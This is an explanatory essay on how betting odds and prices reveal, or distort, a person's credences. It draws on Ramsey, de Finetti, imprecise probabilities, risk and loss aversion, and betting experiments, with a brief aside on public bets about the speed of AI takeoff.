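# When betting odds reveal what forecasters believe

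## Credences, odds and the case for reading one from the other

A bet is an agreement between two people to pay one another according to how an uncertain matter turns out. People usually take a bet only when they think the terms favour them, so philosophers, statisticians and economists have long used the odds someone will accept on an event to measure how probable that person thinks it is. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy each built a theory of probability on this idea in the 1920s and 1930s. The same idea underlies prediction markets, as well as the public bets that people who disagree about the future of artificial intelligence use to try to commit one another to definite positions. How accurately odds measure belief depends on conditions that real bets often fail to meet.

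Suppose Maria puts up $20 on rain in Lisbon tomorrow and Tom puts up $80 against it, and whoever turns out right collects the whole $100. A person's stake is the sum they lose if the bet goes against them, so Maria's stake is $20 and Tom's is $80. The odds are the ratio of the two stakes, in this case 4 to 1 against rain. Write p for Maria's credence in rain, which is her degree of belief that it will rain on a scale from 0 (certain that it won't) to 1 (certain that it will). By her own lights she wins $80 with probability p and loses $20 with probability 1 − p. The expected value of the bet to her is the average of these payoffs, each weighted by its probability:

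80p − 20(1 − p) = 100p − 20 dollars.

This comes to zero when p is 0.20, and 0.20 is therefore her break-even probability. The quick way to find it is to divide her own stake by the sum of both stakes, 20/100. If her credence in rain is above 0.20 she expects to gain from the bet, and if it is below 0.20 she expects to lose. Tom's break-even probability for a dry day is 80/100, or 0.80, which is the same as 0.20 for rain, so the odds fix a single number for the two of them. (Philosophers often use the word "stake" for the whole pot, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* does, and divide the bettor's possible loss by it to get a "betting quotient". The quotient is the break-even probability under another name.)

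An observer who knows only Maria and Tom's odds might report a 20% chance of rain. This is the implied probability, the credence one would infer from the odds if the bet met all the conditions for doing so. Even then, the odds give only a bound on each person's credence, since Maria would also have taken the bet with a credence of 0.60, and Tom with a credence of 0.01. To find a person's actual credence, the observer needs to find the odds at which that person would switch sides.

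### De Finetti's price

De Finetti looked for that point with a unit bet, a ticket that pays £1 if some proposition A is true and nothing if A is false. (Maria's wager has the same form, since she pays $20 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains.) He proposed that a person's credence in A is the price at which they would as readily buy the ticket as sell it. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this to weighing a lump of iron on a balance. The person prefers to buy at low prices and sell at high ones, and the price in between at which they are indifferent corresponds to the point where the scales balance. The £1 prize is the unit of measurement, like a standard kilogram.

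The person must be ready to take either side, because someone who only buys has a reason to name a low price and someone who only sells has a reason to name a high one. A person who might end up on either side has neither reason. Selling a ticket is also a way of betting on the opposite outcome. Whoever sells a ticket on rain for 30p gains 30p if it stays dry and loses 70p if it rains, and so does whoever buys a ticket on a dry day for 70p.

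As *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (Rabinowicz and Eriksson, 2014) states the view, it also requires the ratio of price to prize to be the same for every bet on A that the person regards as fair. Someone who thinks 50p is a fair price for a chance at £1, but only £300 for the same chance at £1,000, has a ratio of 0.5 for the small prize and 0.3 for the large one, so de Finetti's method gives no single answer.

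The balancing price should equal a person's credence in A if they are risk neutral and have no outside stake. Being risk neutral means that they value a gamble at its expected money payoff, and having no outside stake means that they gain and lose nothing from A apart from the bet. Let p be their credence in A and x the price of the ticket in pounds.

1. The expected value of buying is p(1 − x) + (1 − p)(−x) = p − x.
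2. The expected value of selling is p(x − 1) + (1 − p)x = x − p.
3. The person is willing to do either only if neither value is negative, and that requires x = p.

A person whose credence in rain is 0.8 expects to make 10p on a 70p ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and will keep buying until the price reaches 80p.

The algebra is simple, but the assumptions behind it matter more. Both expected values assume that a pound is worth the same whether A turns out true or false, and that the prize is worth its full value, as if the loser paid immediately. They also assume that being offered the bet doesn't change p, although an offer from a well-informed stranger might well change a person's mind. The last step assumes that only expected money motivates the bettor.

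### Ramsey's gambles

People do not value money this way. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli pointed out that a given sum means more to a poor person than to a rich one, and suggested that the value of wealth grows with its logarithm. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* includes an exercise on this. Suppose you own only £1, you value wealth as Bernoulli suggested, and you think there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow. Somebody offers you a unit bet on rain for 40p. You would gain 10p on average, but on Bernoulli's scale the bet is slightly worse than not betting, so you should decline. The most you should pay is about 38p, so an observer using de Finetti's rule would put your credence at 0.38 when it is 0.5.

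In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", Ramsey complained that ordinary bets measure credences inexactly, partly because extra money matters less the more one has and partly because some people are unusually eager or reluctant to bet. He proposed first measuring a person's utilities, the numbers that express how much they value different outcomes, and then working out their credences. But the obvious way to measure utilities is with gambles, and how much a person values a gamble depends on their credences, which are still unknown.

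Ramsey got round this by using a proposition he called ethically neutral. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* explains that whether such a proposition is true or false does not matter in itself to the person. For most of us, the fall of a coin is a good example. If a person definitely prefers one of two prizes, we can offer them a choice between two bets. One gives the better prize on heads and the worse on tails, and the other does the reverse. If they are indifferent between the bets, they must think heads and tails equally likely, and we know this without knowing how much they prefer the better prize. This gives Ramsey one credence of exactly ½ to start from.

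With that coin he could compare differences in value. Suppose a person is indifferent between a gamble that gives outcome a on heads and d on tails, and another that gives b on heads and c on tails. Heads and tails carry equal weight, so u(a) + u(d) = u(b) + u(c), where u stands for utility. This rearranges to u(a) − u(b) = u(c) − u(d), so the step from b to a is as large as the step from d to c. Enough of these comparisons produce a utility scale with evenly spaced divisions. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

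Only then did Ramsey turn to the proposition of interest. Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, sets out this last step. Find a good outcome b, a bad outcome w and a middling outcome m such that the person is indifferent between m for certain and a gamble that gives b if the event E happens and w if it does not. If the person maximises expected utility, then u(m) = u(w) + p(E)(u(b) − u(w)), and therefore

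p(E) = (u(m) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)).

Suppose a woman rates an evening at home at 0 on her own scale, a good dinner out at 30 and a week in Rome at 100. She is indifferent between having the dinner for certain and taking a gamble that sends her to Rome if a particular horse wins and leaves her at home if it loses. Her credence that the horse will win is then 30/100, or 0.30. The prizes must be worth the same to her whether or not the event happens, so a week in Rome would be a poor prize for measuring her credence that Rome's hotel staff will strike.

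De Finetti's price is the special case in which the prizes are $1 and nothing and each extra dollar adds the same amount to the person's utility. Ramsey's version drops the assumption about money but requires asking the subject many more questions, and it still assumes that the subject maximises expected utility. Neth gives an example of someone who doesn't maximise expected utility. Alice and Bob each value every extra dollar the same, and both are sure that a coin is fair. Alice will pay up to 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads, but Bob dislikes risk itself and will pay no more than 10 cents. Ramsey's formula therefore assigns Bob a credence of 0.1 in heads, although his actual credence is 0.5.

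Neth describes Bob using Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory. In this theory a person multiplies the extra value of the better outcome by r(p), a number that depends on its probability p and on the person's attitude to risk. For Alice r(0.5) is 0.5, and for Bob it is 0.1. The formula recovers r(p), which equals the credence only for someone like Alice. But Ramsey's opening step does work for Bob. If he is asked whether he would rather have the dollar on heads or on tails, he has no preference, and we rightly conclude that he thinks the two equally likely. The two gambles are equally risky, so his dislike of risk cannot affect his choice. Neth then uses comparisons of this kind to measure r by itself, which makes it possible to work back to Bob's other credences.

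### Whether bets define belief or are evidence of it

Calling 0.1 a misreading of Bob takes a side in an old dispute. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, calls the positions constructivism and realism. Constructivists hold that having a credence of 0.3 in rain consists in being disposed to accept certain bets or prefer certain gambles. Realists hold that the credence is a distinct state of mind, which we may be able to measure by looking at preferences. De Finetti was a constructivist, since he identified credences with betting quotients. Ramsey is harder to place because he wrote of a psychological method for measuring belief, but also wrote that his proposal "amounts roughly to defining" a degree of belief by the odds.

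Betting odds can mislead an observer about someone's credence only if that credence is something other than the price he would pay for a bet. Bob calls a coin fair but would pay 0.1 for a unit bet on heads. If his credence is defined as that price, he believes to degree 0.1 that the coin will land heads, and an observer who reads his credence from the price cannot be mistaken. If his credence is something else, and is 0.5 as his calling the coin fair suggests, the observer is wrong by 0.4.

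Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek rejected the first view in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). They argued that betting behaviour depends on what a person wants as well as what they believe, and that someone could have beliefs without any preferences. They imagined a Zen Buddhist monk who has given up all preferences. The monk would neither buy nor sell a bet at any price, yet may be quite confident that it will rain this afternoon. If credences consisted in betting dispositions, or in preferences of any kind, the monk could have no credences. Eriksson and Hájek concluded that we should treat degree of belief as a primitive concept, one that isn't defined in terms of anything more basic and is justified by its role in our best theory of rational belief and decision.

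Neth observes that many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, yet also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities makes both choices maximise expected utility, so a definition of credence that presupposes such maximising implies that these people have no credences. But they presumably relied on their sense of the probabilities when they chose. Neth also describes an agent who ranks outcomes only as good or bad. Ramsey's formula needs an outcome of intermediate value, and this agent has none, but it seems odd to conclude that the agent cannot think rain more likely than snow.

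A constructivist might fall back on a hypothetical and define a credence as the price a person would name if they wanted only money and valued every gamble at its expected payoff. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, which rejects the definition of credence by actual betting, uses such an imaginary double to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability. But the double has the same beliefs as the original person and quite different desires, and I think describing it that way already assumes the credences that the prices were supposed to define.

 

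If we can imagine a forecaster's desires changing while their beliefs stay the same, we already have a notion of belief that does not come from betting prices.

The second view, that bets are evidence of credence, requires much less. Credence has to be only one of the things that affect a person's price, and the observer has to know enough about the others. The monk is not a counterexample to this view, because someone who never bets supplies no evidence either way. Bob's bets give a distorted picture of his credences, but an observer who learns how he feels about risk can correct for it. Eriksson and Hájek also criticise Richard Jeffrey's more modest position that bets measure credences. Their criticism is a good one against anyone who expects the measurement to work whatever the bettor's motives, but it leaves open the possibility that bets measure credences under stated conditions.

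A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee one side a loss. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and a person values a ticket that pays £1 if A is true at 40p, one on B at 20p and one on "A or B" at 50p. A bookmaker sells them the first two tickets for 60p and buys the third from them for 50p. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the person loses 10p. The Dutch book theorem shows that anyone whose prices break the laws of probability is open to a sure loss like this. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss at prices that obey those laws. The theorems give a reason for prices to cohere with one another, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes plain, the argument assumes rather than proves that the prices match the person's beliefs. Someone who thinks rain as likely as not, but to whom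 a pound is worth twice as much in the rain, will price a small bet on rain at two thirds of the prize and a small bet on a dry day at one third. The two prices add up to one, so no bookmaker can exploit them, but neither matches the person's credence of 0.5.

### The conditions

An observer can read a credence straight off the odds when all of the following hold.

- The observer knows the price at which the bettor would take either side, and not just that they accepted or refused one offer.
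- The bettor is risk neutral over the sums in question.
- The stakes are comparable: they matter to both bettors to a similar degree, and are large enough to repay thought but too small to bring in risk aversion.
- The bettor has no outside stake in the event, and so no use for the bet as a hedge (a bet taken to offset such a stake).
- Money is worth the same to the bettor whichever way the event turns out.
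- The bettor reports the true limit, which an ordinary haggle over terms gives them reason to hide.
- The offer of the bet changes neither the bettor's credence nor the event, and the bettor has no motive besides the money.
- The odds are one person's own, whereas a market price comes out of the trades of many.
- The loser pays promptly and in full, and the winner is in a position to enjoy the money.

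### Fast and slow takeoff

The last condition is especially hard to meet in bets about AI, where one side may expect the world to change beyond recognition before the bet comes due. Much of the disagreement is about takeoff, the transition from AI as one useful technology among many to AI that transforms the world. In a slow takeoff, years of visibly accelerating economic growth precede the transformation, whereas a fast takeoff gives little economic warning.

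The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a test proposed by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who thinks a slow takeoff is more likely. The takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. World output now doubles roughly every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be an unprecedented economic upheaval. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated Christiano, expects a fast takeoff and doubts that output is the right thing to watch, since regulation could keep products such as self-driving cars off the road until it no longer mattered. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third, so the two positions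 differ in degree.

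## What accepting, refusing or pricing a bet shows

Maria and Tom's bet showed only which side of the break-even probability each of them was on. Similarly, if Christiano had given no figure for a slow takeoff and had only accepted an even-money bet that one would happen, we would know just that his credence was at least 0.50 and his opponent's was at most 0.50. They could disagree completely or hardly at all.

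### Narrowing the range

Further offers narrow the range. Suppose Priya's credence in rain tomorrow is 0.40, and an observer who doesn't know this offers her tickets that pay $100 if it rains.

- At $50 she declines, so her credence is at most 0.50.
- At $25 she buys, so it is at least 0.25.
- At $37 she buys, so it is at least 0.37.
- At $44 she declines, so it is at most 0.44.

Each offer near the middle of the remaining range cuts that range roughly in half, and seven offers are enough to narrow it to less than 0.01. This works only if Priya treats every offer as if it were the last. If she expects cheaper tickets later, she may turn down one at $37 that she would have bought if it were the only one offered.

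In 1962, de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage described how to get round this by making all the offers at once. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, retell their example with prices in euros. A hundred tickets each pay €100 if A is true, and they cost €1, €2 and so on up to €100. Another hundred, at the same prices, each pay €100 if A is false. Someone with a credence of 0.63 in A does best to buy the 63 cheapest tickets on A, for €2,016, and the 37 cheapest tickets against it, for €703, so an observer can find the credence by counting the tickets.

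A forecaster can also reveal a range for her credence by quoting prices. If she offers only to buy a $100 ticket at $25, her credence could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1. If she also offers to sell one at $35, it must be between 0.25 and 0.35. De Finetti's method, in which she quotes a single price and the customer chooses whether she buys or sells, reveals the most. Suppose her credence is 0.30. If she quotes $20, the customer may buy a ticket from her that she thinks is worth $30. If she quotes $40, the customer may sell her one. She expects to lose $10 in either case, and she can rule out an expected loss only by quoting $30.

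This protection matters to her only while she doesn't know which side the customer will take. If she knows that the customer thinks rain has a 60% chance, she can quote $55, wait for the customer to buy, and expect to make $25. An observer who took $55 as a sign of her credence would be wrong by 0.25.

### What a refusal shows

Someone may refuse a bet because their credence is on the wrong side of the break-even probability, or because they think the odds favour them by too little to be worth the trouble. If S is the sum of both stakes, q is the break-even probability and p is the person's credence, their expected gain is S(p − q). Maria's bet on rain in Lisbon had a pot of $100 and a break-even probability of 0.20, so a person with a credence of 0.25 would expect to gain $5. They would also have to agree with Tom on what counts as rain, find someone to settle disputes and collect the money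 afterwards. If this takes half an hour and they value their time at $40 an hour, arranging the bet costs them $20, so they should refuse it.

In general, if arranging the bet costs c, a person accepts only when S(p − q) is greater than c, which means that

p > q + c/S.

For Maria's side of the bet, this threshold is 0.20 + 20/100, or 0.40. For Tom's side, the credence in rain must be below 0.20 − 20/100, or zero, so even someone certain of a dry day would gain nothing by betting. A person who refuses both sides could therefore have any credence from 0 to 0.40. At the same odds, a $1,000 pot narrows the range to between 0.18 and 0.22, and a $10,000 pot narrows it to between 0.198 and 0.202. But with a $10,000 pot, one side risks $2,000 and the other $8,000, and many people would refuse just because they dislike the risk.

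The same cost can keep two people who disagree from betting. If each has to spend $20 worth of time on a $100 pot, no odds will suit both unless their credences differ by more than 0.40. Colleagues with credences of 0.30 and 0.60 would therefore be sensible not to bet. People who declined a public offer of bets on AI benchmarks in 2022 may likewise have thought the odds were against them, or just not favourable enough to be worth their time.

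### People with no single price

So far we have assumed that everyone has an exact credence for the observer to find. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives an example where this is hard to believe. A stranger approaches you in the street and pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is it that the next object will be toothpaste? Any exact figure seems arbitrary, and many philosophers would say that a reasonable person's credence covers a range, perhaps from 0.10 to 0.80.

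De Finetti's method does not allow for this. He assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a ticket at some price must be happy to sell it at that price, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* to its entry on imprecise probabilities explains. The statistician Cedric Smith dropped this assumption in 1961. In his system, a person will buy at low prices and sell at high ones, and may do neither at the prices in between. Peter Walley built a general theory on this idea in 1991. In his theory, the highest price a person would pay for a £1 ticket is their lower probability, and the lowest price at which they would sell it is their upper probability. Someone who would pay up to 30p and sell for no less than 55p has a lower probability of 0.30 and an upper probability of 0.55. De Finetti's method is the special case in which the two are equal.

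The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes such a person's state of mind as a committee. Each member has an exact credence, and together these credences cover the range. At 40p some members want to buy and others want to sell, so the committee as a whole has no preference.

An observer can tell indifference from having no preference by improving the offer slightly. If Priya's credence is exactly 0.40, she is indifferent about paying 40p for a £1 ticket and will pay 39p. Someone whose credence covers the range from 0.30 to 0.55 has no preference at either price.

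De Finetti and Savage admitted that real people hesitate over some bets, but thought this showed only that people had not worked out their credences or that an observer did not know what those credences were. They compared this to knowing only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle. We can then say only that its area lies between two limits, even though the triangle has a definite area.

### Ellsberg's urn

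An example that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 is difficult to reconcile with that view. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one at random, and you can win a prize by betting on its colour. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of them would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

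Let r, b and y be a person's credences in the three colours. If they would rather bet on red than blue, r must be greater than b. If they prefer "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow", b + y must be greater than r + y, so b must be greater than r. No credences satisfy both conditions. Vicig and Seidenfeld point out that an exact credence in blue that the person hasn't yet worked out couldn't explain these choices, because any value would conflict with at least one of them.

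These people seem to prefer bets with known chances, which economists call ambiguity aversion. A simple way to model this is to assume that a person judges each bet by the mixture of marbles that would be worst for it. A bet on red then has a chance of 1/3, and a bet on blue has a chance of zero, since there may be no blue marbles. A bet on "blue or yellow" has a chance of 2/3, but a bet on "red or yellow" has a chance of only 1/3, since there may be no yellow marbles.

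Ambiguity aversion distorts prices as well as choices. Suppose a person with a milder form of it would pay 33p for a £1 ticket on red and 20p each for £1 tickets on blue and yellow. One of the tickets is bound to win, but the three prices add up to 73p. An observer who took the prices as credences would attribute to this person probabilities that sum to 0.73 rather than 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the pattern has appeared in many experiments, though in some it was rarer than people usually suppose. It also describes Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein's different explanation. In ordinary life, a stranger who offers a bet often knows something we don't, and people may suspect the same of whoever offers the bet on the urn. If so, someone who avoids betting on blue might still have an exact credence in blue.

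### The gap between buying and selling prices

The same difficulty arises whenever someone quotes two prices. Suppose three forecasters each offer to buy a ticket that pays £1 if some event happens for 30p, and to sell one for 50p. Nina's credence covers the range from 0.30 to 0.50. Ben's is exactly 0.40, but he worries that anyone who wants to trade with him is better informed. Carla's is also 0.40, and she wants an expected profit of 10p on every ticket. An observer who took the midpoint of the prices as each forecaster's credence would be right about Ben and Carla but wrong about Nina, who has no exact credence.

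In *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities*, Nau (1999) argued that such gaps come partly from incomplete beliefs and partly from strategy. He proposed letting people set a different limit on how much they would risk at each price. Suppose Ben has £100 and offers to spend either all of it on tickets at 30p or only £20 of it on tickets at 40p, and lets his opponent choose. An opponent with a credence of 0.20 expects to make about £33 by selling at 30p and £10 by selling at 40p, so she picks the lower price. An opponent with a credence of 0.35 would expect to lose money at 30p, so she picks the higher one. Ben therefore pays a lower price to the more doubtful opponent, without having to know beforehand which kind he faces. The limits show how his prices change with the amount at risk, but not how much of the gap at any one amount comes from imprecise belief.

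"Mixing bets" are an attempt to isolate imprecise belief. Schmidt (2019), in *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*, gives each subject a choice of lotteries for a fixed prize. For a bet on rain, the options might be these:

- a 60% chance of the prize if it rains, and nothing if it stays dry
- a 40% chance of the prize if it stays dry, and nothing if it rains
- a 24% chance of the prize whatever the weather

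Someone whose credence in rain is exactly 0.35 values the bet on rain at 0.21, the bet on a dry day at 0.26 and the 24% chance at 0.24, and so bets on a dry day. Someone whose credence covers the range from 0.20 to 0.50, and who judges each option by its worst case, values the bet on rain at only 0.20 × 0.60, or 0.12, and the bet on a dry day at 0.50 × 0.40, or 0.20. The 24% chance is still worth 0.24, so it is the best of the three.

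To see why this separates the two people, let q be the chance of the prize if it rains and 1 − q the chance if it stays dry. The weatherproof option gives a chance of q(1 − q) in any weather. For a person with an exact credence p in rain, it beats the bet on rain only if p is less than 1 − q, and it beats the bet on a dry day only if p is greater than 1 − q, so it can't beat both. At most, the person is indifferent among the three options at a single value of q, where 1 − q equals p. Someone who picks the weatherproof option at two or more values of q must therefore have a credence that covers a range, provided that they understand the task and trust the lottery.

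This setup removes some of the other reasons for a gap. The prize is always the same and only the chance of winning it changes, so it doesn't matter how much the subject values extra money. The subject also has no reason to hold out for a profit margin, because there is nobody to bargain with. Suspicion is harder to rule out, since a subject who thinks the experimenter has rigged the event against them may also prefer the option that doesn't depend on it.

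Schmidt tried the method on 43 people in Frankfurt, with a prize of €10. When the event was drawing a dotted ball from an urn with an unknown number of dotted balls, about 45% of the subjects chose the mixed option at two or more values of q. The share was nearly as high when the event was another participant's choice in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or betray the other. About 15% chose the mixed option that often for a blue ball, although they knew exactly how many balls were blue, so some of the 45% were probably also mixing out of confusion or for some unrelated reason. The method can't detect a wide range of credences in people who enjoy ambiguity, because they have no use for the mixed option however wide their range is.

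### Whether a rational person must have one price

De Finetti and Savage used their 200 tickets to argue that it is a mistake to have different prices for buying and selling a bet. Suppose a person would buy tickets on A only up to €53 and sell them only from €73 upwards, which means buying tickets against A only up to €27. This person buys 80 tickets and, whether A is true or false, finishes €90 worse off than someone with a credence of 0.63, who buys 100.

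Vicig and Seidenfeld reply that this is a mistake only if the person considers each ticket separately. The 20 unbought tickets cost €910 together, and exactly ten of them will pay €100 each. Anyone can see, without an exact credence in A, that buying all 20 makes a certain profit of €90.

Elga made the objection harder to answer by offering the bets one after the other. A person hears the terms of both bets at the start and learns nothing between them that changes their view of the weather. The first bet wins $15 if tomorrow is dry and loses $10 if it rains. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it is dry. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so it would be foolish to refuse both. A person with an exact credence never refuses both, because the first bet is favourable whenever their credence in rain is below 0.60 and the second whenever it is above 0.40. But if a person's credence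 ranges from 0.10 to 0.80, each bet looks good to some members of the committee and bad to others. It seems that this person may refuse the first bet and then the second.

One could tell this person to bet as if their credence were 0.45, the midpoint of the range. Elga replies that they would then have to value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45. If the evidence is too vague to justify an exact credence, it is hard to see how it could justify an exact price.

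A better reply is that a person who judges by the worst case can look ahead. Someone who has taken the first bet, on a dry day, will also take the second, because it replaces a possible loss with a certain gain of $5. Someone who has refused the first bet will refuse the second too, since at a credence of 0.10 it has an expected loss of $7.50. A person who foresees this knows that the first decision is a choice between both bets and neither, and so takes both. Elga accepted the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), but noted that judging by the worst case has the odd consequence of sometimes requiring people to pay to avoid learning something relevant. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, held instead that a reasonable rule can allow people to refuse both bets.

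Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, doubts that people with imprecise credences can look ahead in this way. She imagines a bookmaker who offers someone a bet at a price inside their range, then comes back five minutes later to say the betting slips have blown away and makes the same offer again. The person may well answer differently, because they decided on a whim the first time. People who decide on a whim cannot predict how they will respond to a second bet, so they cannot plan the first one around it.

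Even if Elga is right about perfectly rational people, actual forecasters may have no single price, and Mahtani's bookmaker shows how this limits what an observer can learn from their bets. If a forecaster's credence runs from 0.10 to 0.80, they might accept an even-money bet today and refuse the same bet tomorrow. The acceptance shows only that the top of the range is at least 0.50, and the refusal shows only that the bottom is at most 0.50. An observer who concluded from the acceptance that the forecaster's credence was at least 0.50 would wrongly rule out more than half of the range. To find the whole range, the observer would have to repeat offers at many prices and note which ones get varying answers.

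## Risk neutrality and the size of the stakes

Even a forecaster with one exact credence may turn down a bet that should make money on average, because losing would hurt her more than winning would help. The break-even probability gives equal weight to a dollar lost and a dollar won, but people rarely do, particularly when the sums are large.

### The break-even credence of a cautious bettor

A person's utility function u gives the value u(x) they place on having total wealth x. If every extra dollar adds the same amount of utility, the graph of u is a straight line and the person is risk neutral. If every extra dollar adds less than the one before, u is concave, meaning its graph flattens as it rises, and the person is risk averse. They would rather have $50 for certain than a 50% chance of $100.

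Suppose someone with wealth W can risk a dollars to win b dollars on an event, and has no outside stake in it. They are indifferent about the bet when their credence p satisfies

p·u(W + b) + (1 − p)·u(W − a) = u(W),

which rearranges to

p = (u(W) − u(W − a)) / (u(W + b) − u(W − a)).

This is a/(a + b), the ordinary break-even probability, if u is a straight line. It is always higher if u is concave, because each dollar the bettor might lose is worth more to them than each dollar they might win.

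Suppose Dana can risk $1,500 to win $500, a bet with a break-even probability of 0.75. If her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, as Bernoulli suggested, and she has $10,000, she needs a credence of at least ln(10,000/8,500) / ln(10,500/8,500), or about 0.77, to take the bet. If she has only $2,000, losing would leave her with $500, and she needs a credence of at least ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86. The same calculation for the other side of the bet gives the last column of this table.

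| Wealth of a logarithmic bettor | Bets $1,500 on the event if their credence is above | Bets $500 against the event if their credence is below |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0.861 | 0.660 |
| $10,000 | 0.769 | 0.732 |
| $100,000 | 0.752 | 0.748 |

A bettor with $2,000 will refuse both sides of the bet at any credence between 0.66 and 0.86. If Dana has $2,000 and a credence of 0.80, she will decline to risk the $1,500, and an observer who concludes that her credence is at most 0.75 will be wrong. Her acceptance would be better evidence, because a risk-averse person who takes the bet must have a credence above 0.75. The usual lower bound therefore still holds, though it is lower than it needs to be.

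A simple approximation shows what the error depends on. If S is the sum of both stakes and q is the ordinary break-even probability, a logarithmic bettor needs a credence of about

q + (S/2W)·q(1 − q).

For Dana with $10,000 this gives 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.1875, or 0.769. The error is proportional to the size of the pot relative to the bettor's wealth, and for a given pot it is greatest at even odds. (The approximation is poorer when the bettor could lose most of what they have. With $2,000 it gives 0.84 rather than 0.86.)

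Someone who can escape the worst consequences of a loss will act less cautiously. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Outside options and risk attitude*, proved that gaining a fallback, such as bankruptcy protection, always makes a person's choices less risk averse. They concluded that choices reveal only a lower bound on how risk averse the person really is. If Dana has $2,000 but her parents would top her up to $1,000 after a loss, the credence she needs to accept the bet falls from 0.86 to 0.76. If they would top her up to $1,500, it falls to 0.56. She would then accept with a credence of 0.60, so an observer who doesn't know about her parents can't even infer that her credence is at least 0.75.

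### Large sums and small sums

Betting less reduces the error. If Dana has $2,000 and risks $15 to win $5, she needs a credence of 0.751 under the logarithmic formula, almost exactly the 0.75 implied by the odds.

But small sums give her little reason to think about the question or answer it honestly. Many experiments on belief pay a fixed sum minus a penalty proportional to the square of the error in the reported probability. With a top payment of $1, someone whose credence is 0.60 expects to earn 76 cents by reporting 0.60 and 75 cents by reporting 0.50, and few people would work hard for the extra cent. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010), in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, noted that top payments of less than $1 were common in such experiments, and that two of them gave each subject 10 cents from which to pay the penalties. With a top payment of $100, reporting 0.50 would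 lower the same person's expected earnings by a dollar, but the difference between a good and a bad outcome would be large enough for risk aversion to matter.

Risk aversion pulls reports under this rule towards 0.50, since a person who reports 0.50 receives the same payment whatever happens. It may seem that higher pay must strengthen the pull, but that depends on the utility function. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, showed that the result turns on relative risk aversion, which measures how steeply the value of an extra dollar falls as a person's income grows by a given percentage. If relative risk aversion is the same at every income, multiplying all the payments by ten leaves the reports unchanged. If it rises with income, higher pay makes the reports more biased. (This treats the payments as the person's whole income. Dana's bet is different, because she also has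 wealth that doesn't grow with the bet.)

Armantier and Treich tested this in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, with 301 current and former university students. The students reported probabilities for 30 events involving the roll of two ten-sided dice. Each event had a known chance, between 3% and 90%, so the researchers could compare each report with the right answer. In the high-pay group, the top payment was slightly more than a graduate's average monthly starting salary. Another group received a flat fee regardless of their reports.

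The high-pay group's reports were closer to 0.50 than the control group's, and so further from the true chances. The flat-fee group's reports were less biased than the control group's but noisier. These students more often gave the less likely of two events the higher probability, and more often put an event on the wrong side of 50%. A researcher who wants an average over hundreds of people might accept this noise, since much of it would cancel out, but an observer trying to learn what one forecaster believes from one bet can't average it away.

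### Why caution over small sums needs another explanation

A logarithmic bettor with more than $1,100 would accept a coin toss that loses $100 or wins $110. Many people with far more money would refuse it. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that explaining their refusal with a more sharply curved utility function leads to absurd predictions about larger bets. A version of the argument uses only arithmetic. Suppose a person maximises expected utility and would refuse this coin toss at any level of wealth.

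1. Since they refuse, the $110 they might win must add no more utility than the $100 they might lose would take away.
2. The last of the dollars won is the least valuable of the 110, and the last of the dollars lost is the most valuable of the 100. A dollar at the top of this $210 range is therefore worth at most 100/110, or 10/11, of a dollar at the bottom.
3. This holds at every level of wealth, so the value of a dollar falls by at least one eleventh each time the person becomes $210 richer.
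4. Call the value of a dollar at their present wealth one unit. The next $210 is worth at most 210 units, the $210 after that at most 210 × 10/11, and so on. The series adds up to 2,310 units, so no fortune, however large, can add more than that.
5. In the other direction, the first $210 they lose costs at least 210 units, the next at least 210 × 1.1, and so on. After eight steps they have lost $1,680 and more than 2,400 units.

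This person would therefore refuse a coin toss that would either lose them $1,680 or win them a billion dollars. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so the curvature of people's utility for wealth can't be the main reason they turn down small favourable bets. Bob paid only 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if he wins a fair coin toss, and Neth gives this argument as one reason to describe him as having a separate attitude to risk rather than a curved utility function.

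One alternative is loss aversion, which is part of the prospect theory of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In their theory, people judge outcomes as gains and losses from a starting point instead of as levels of wealth, and a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. Suppose that it counts λ times as much and that utility is otherwise a straight line. The person is then indifferent when p·b = (1 − p)·λa, so the credence they need is

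λa / (λa + b).
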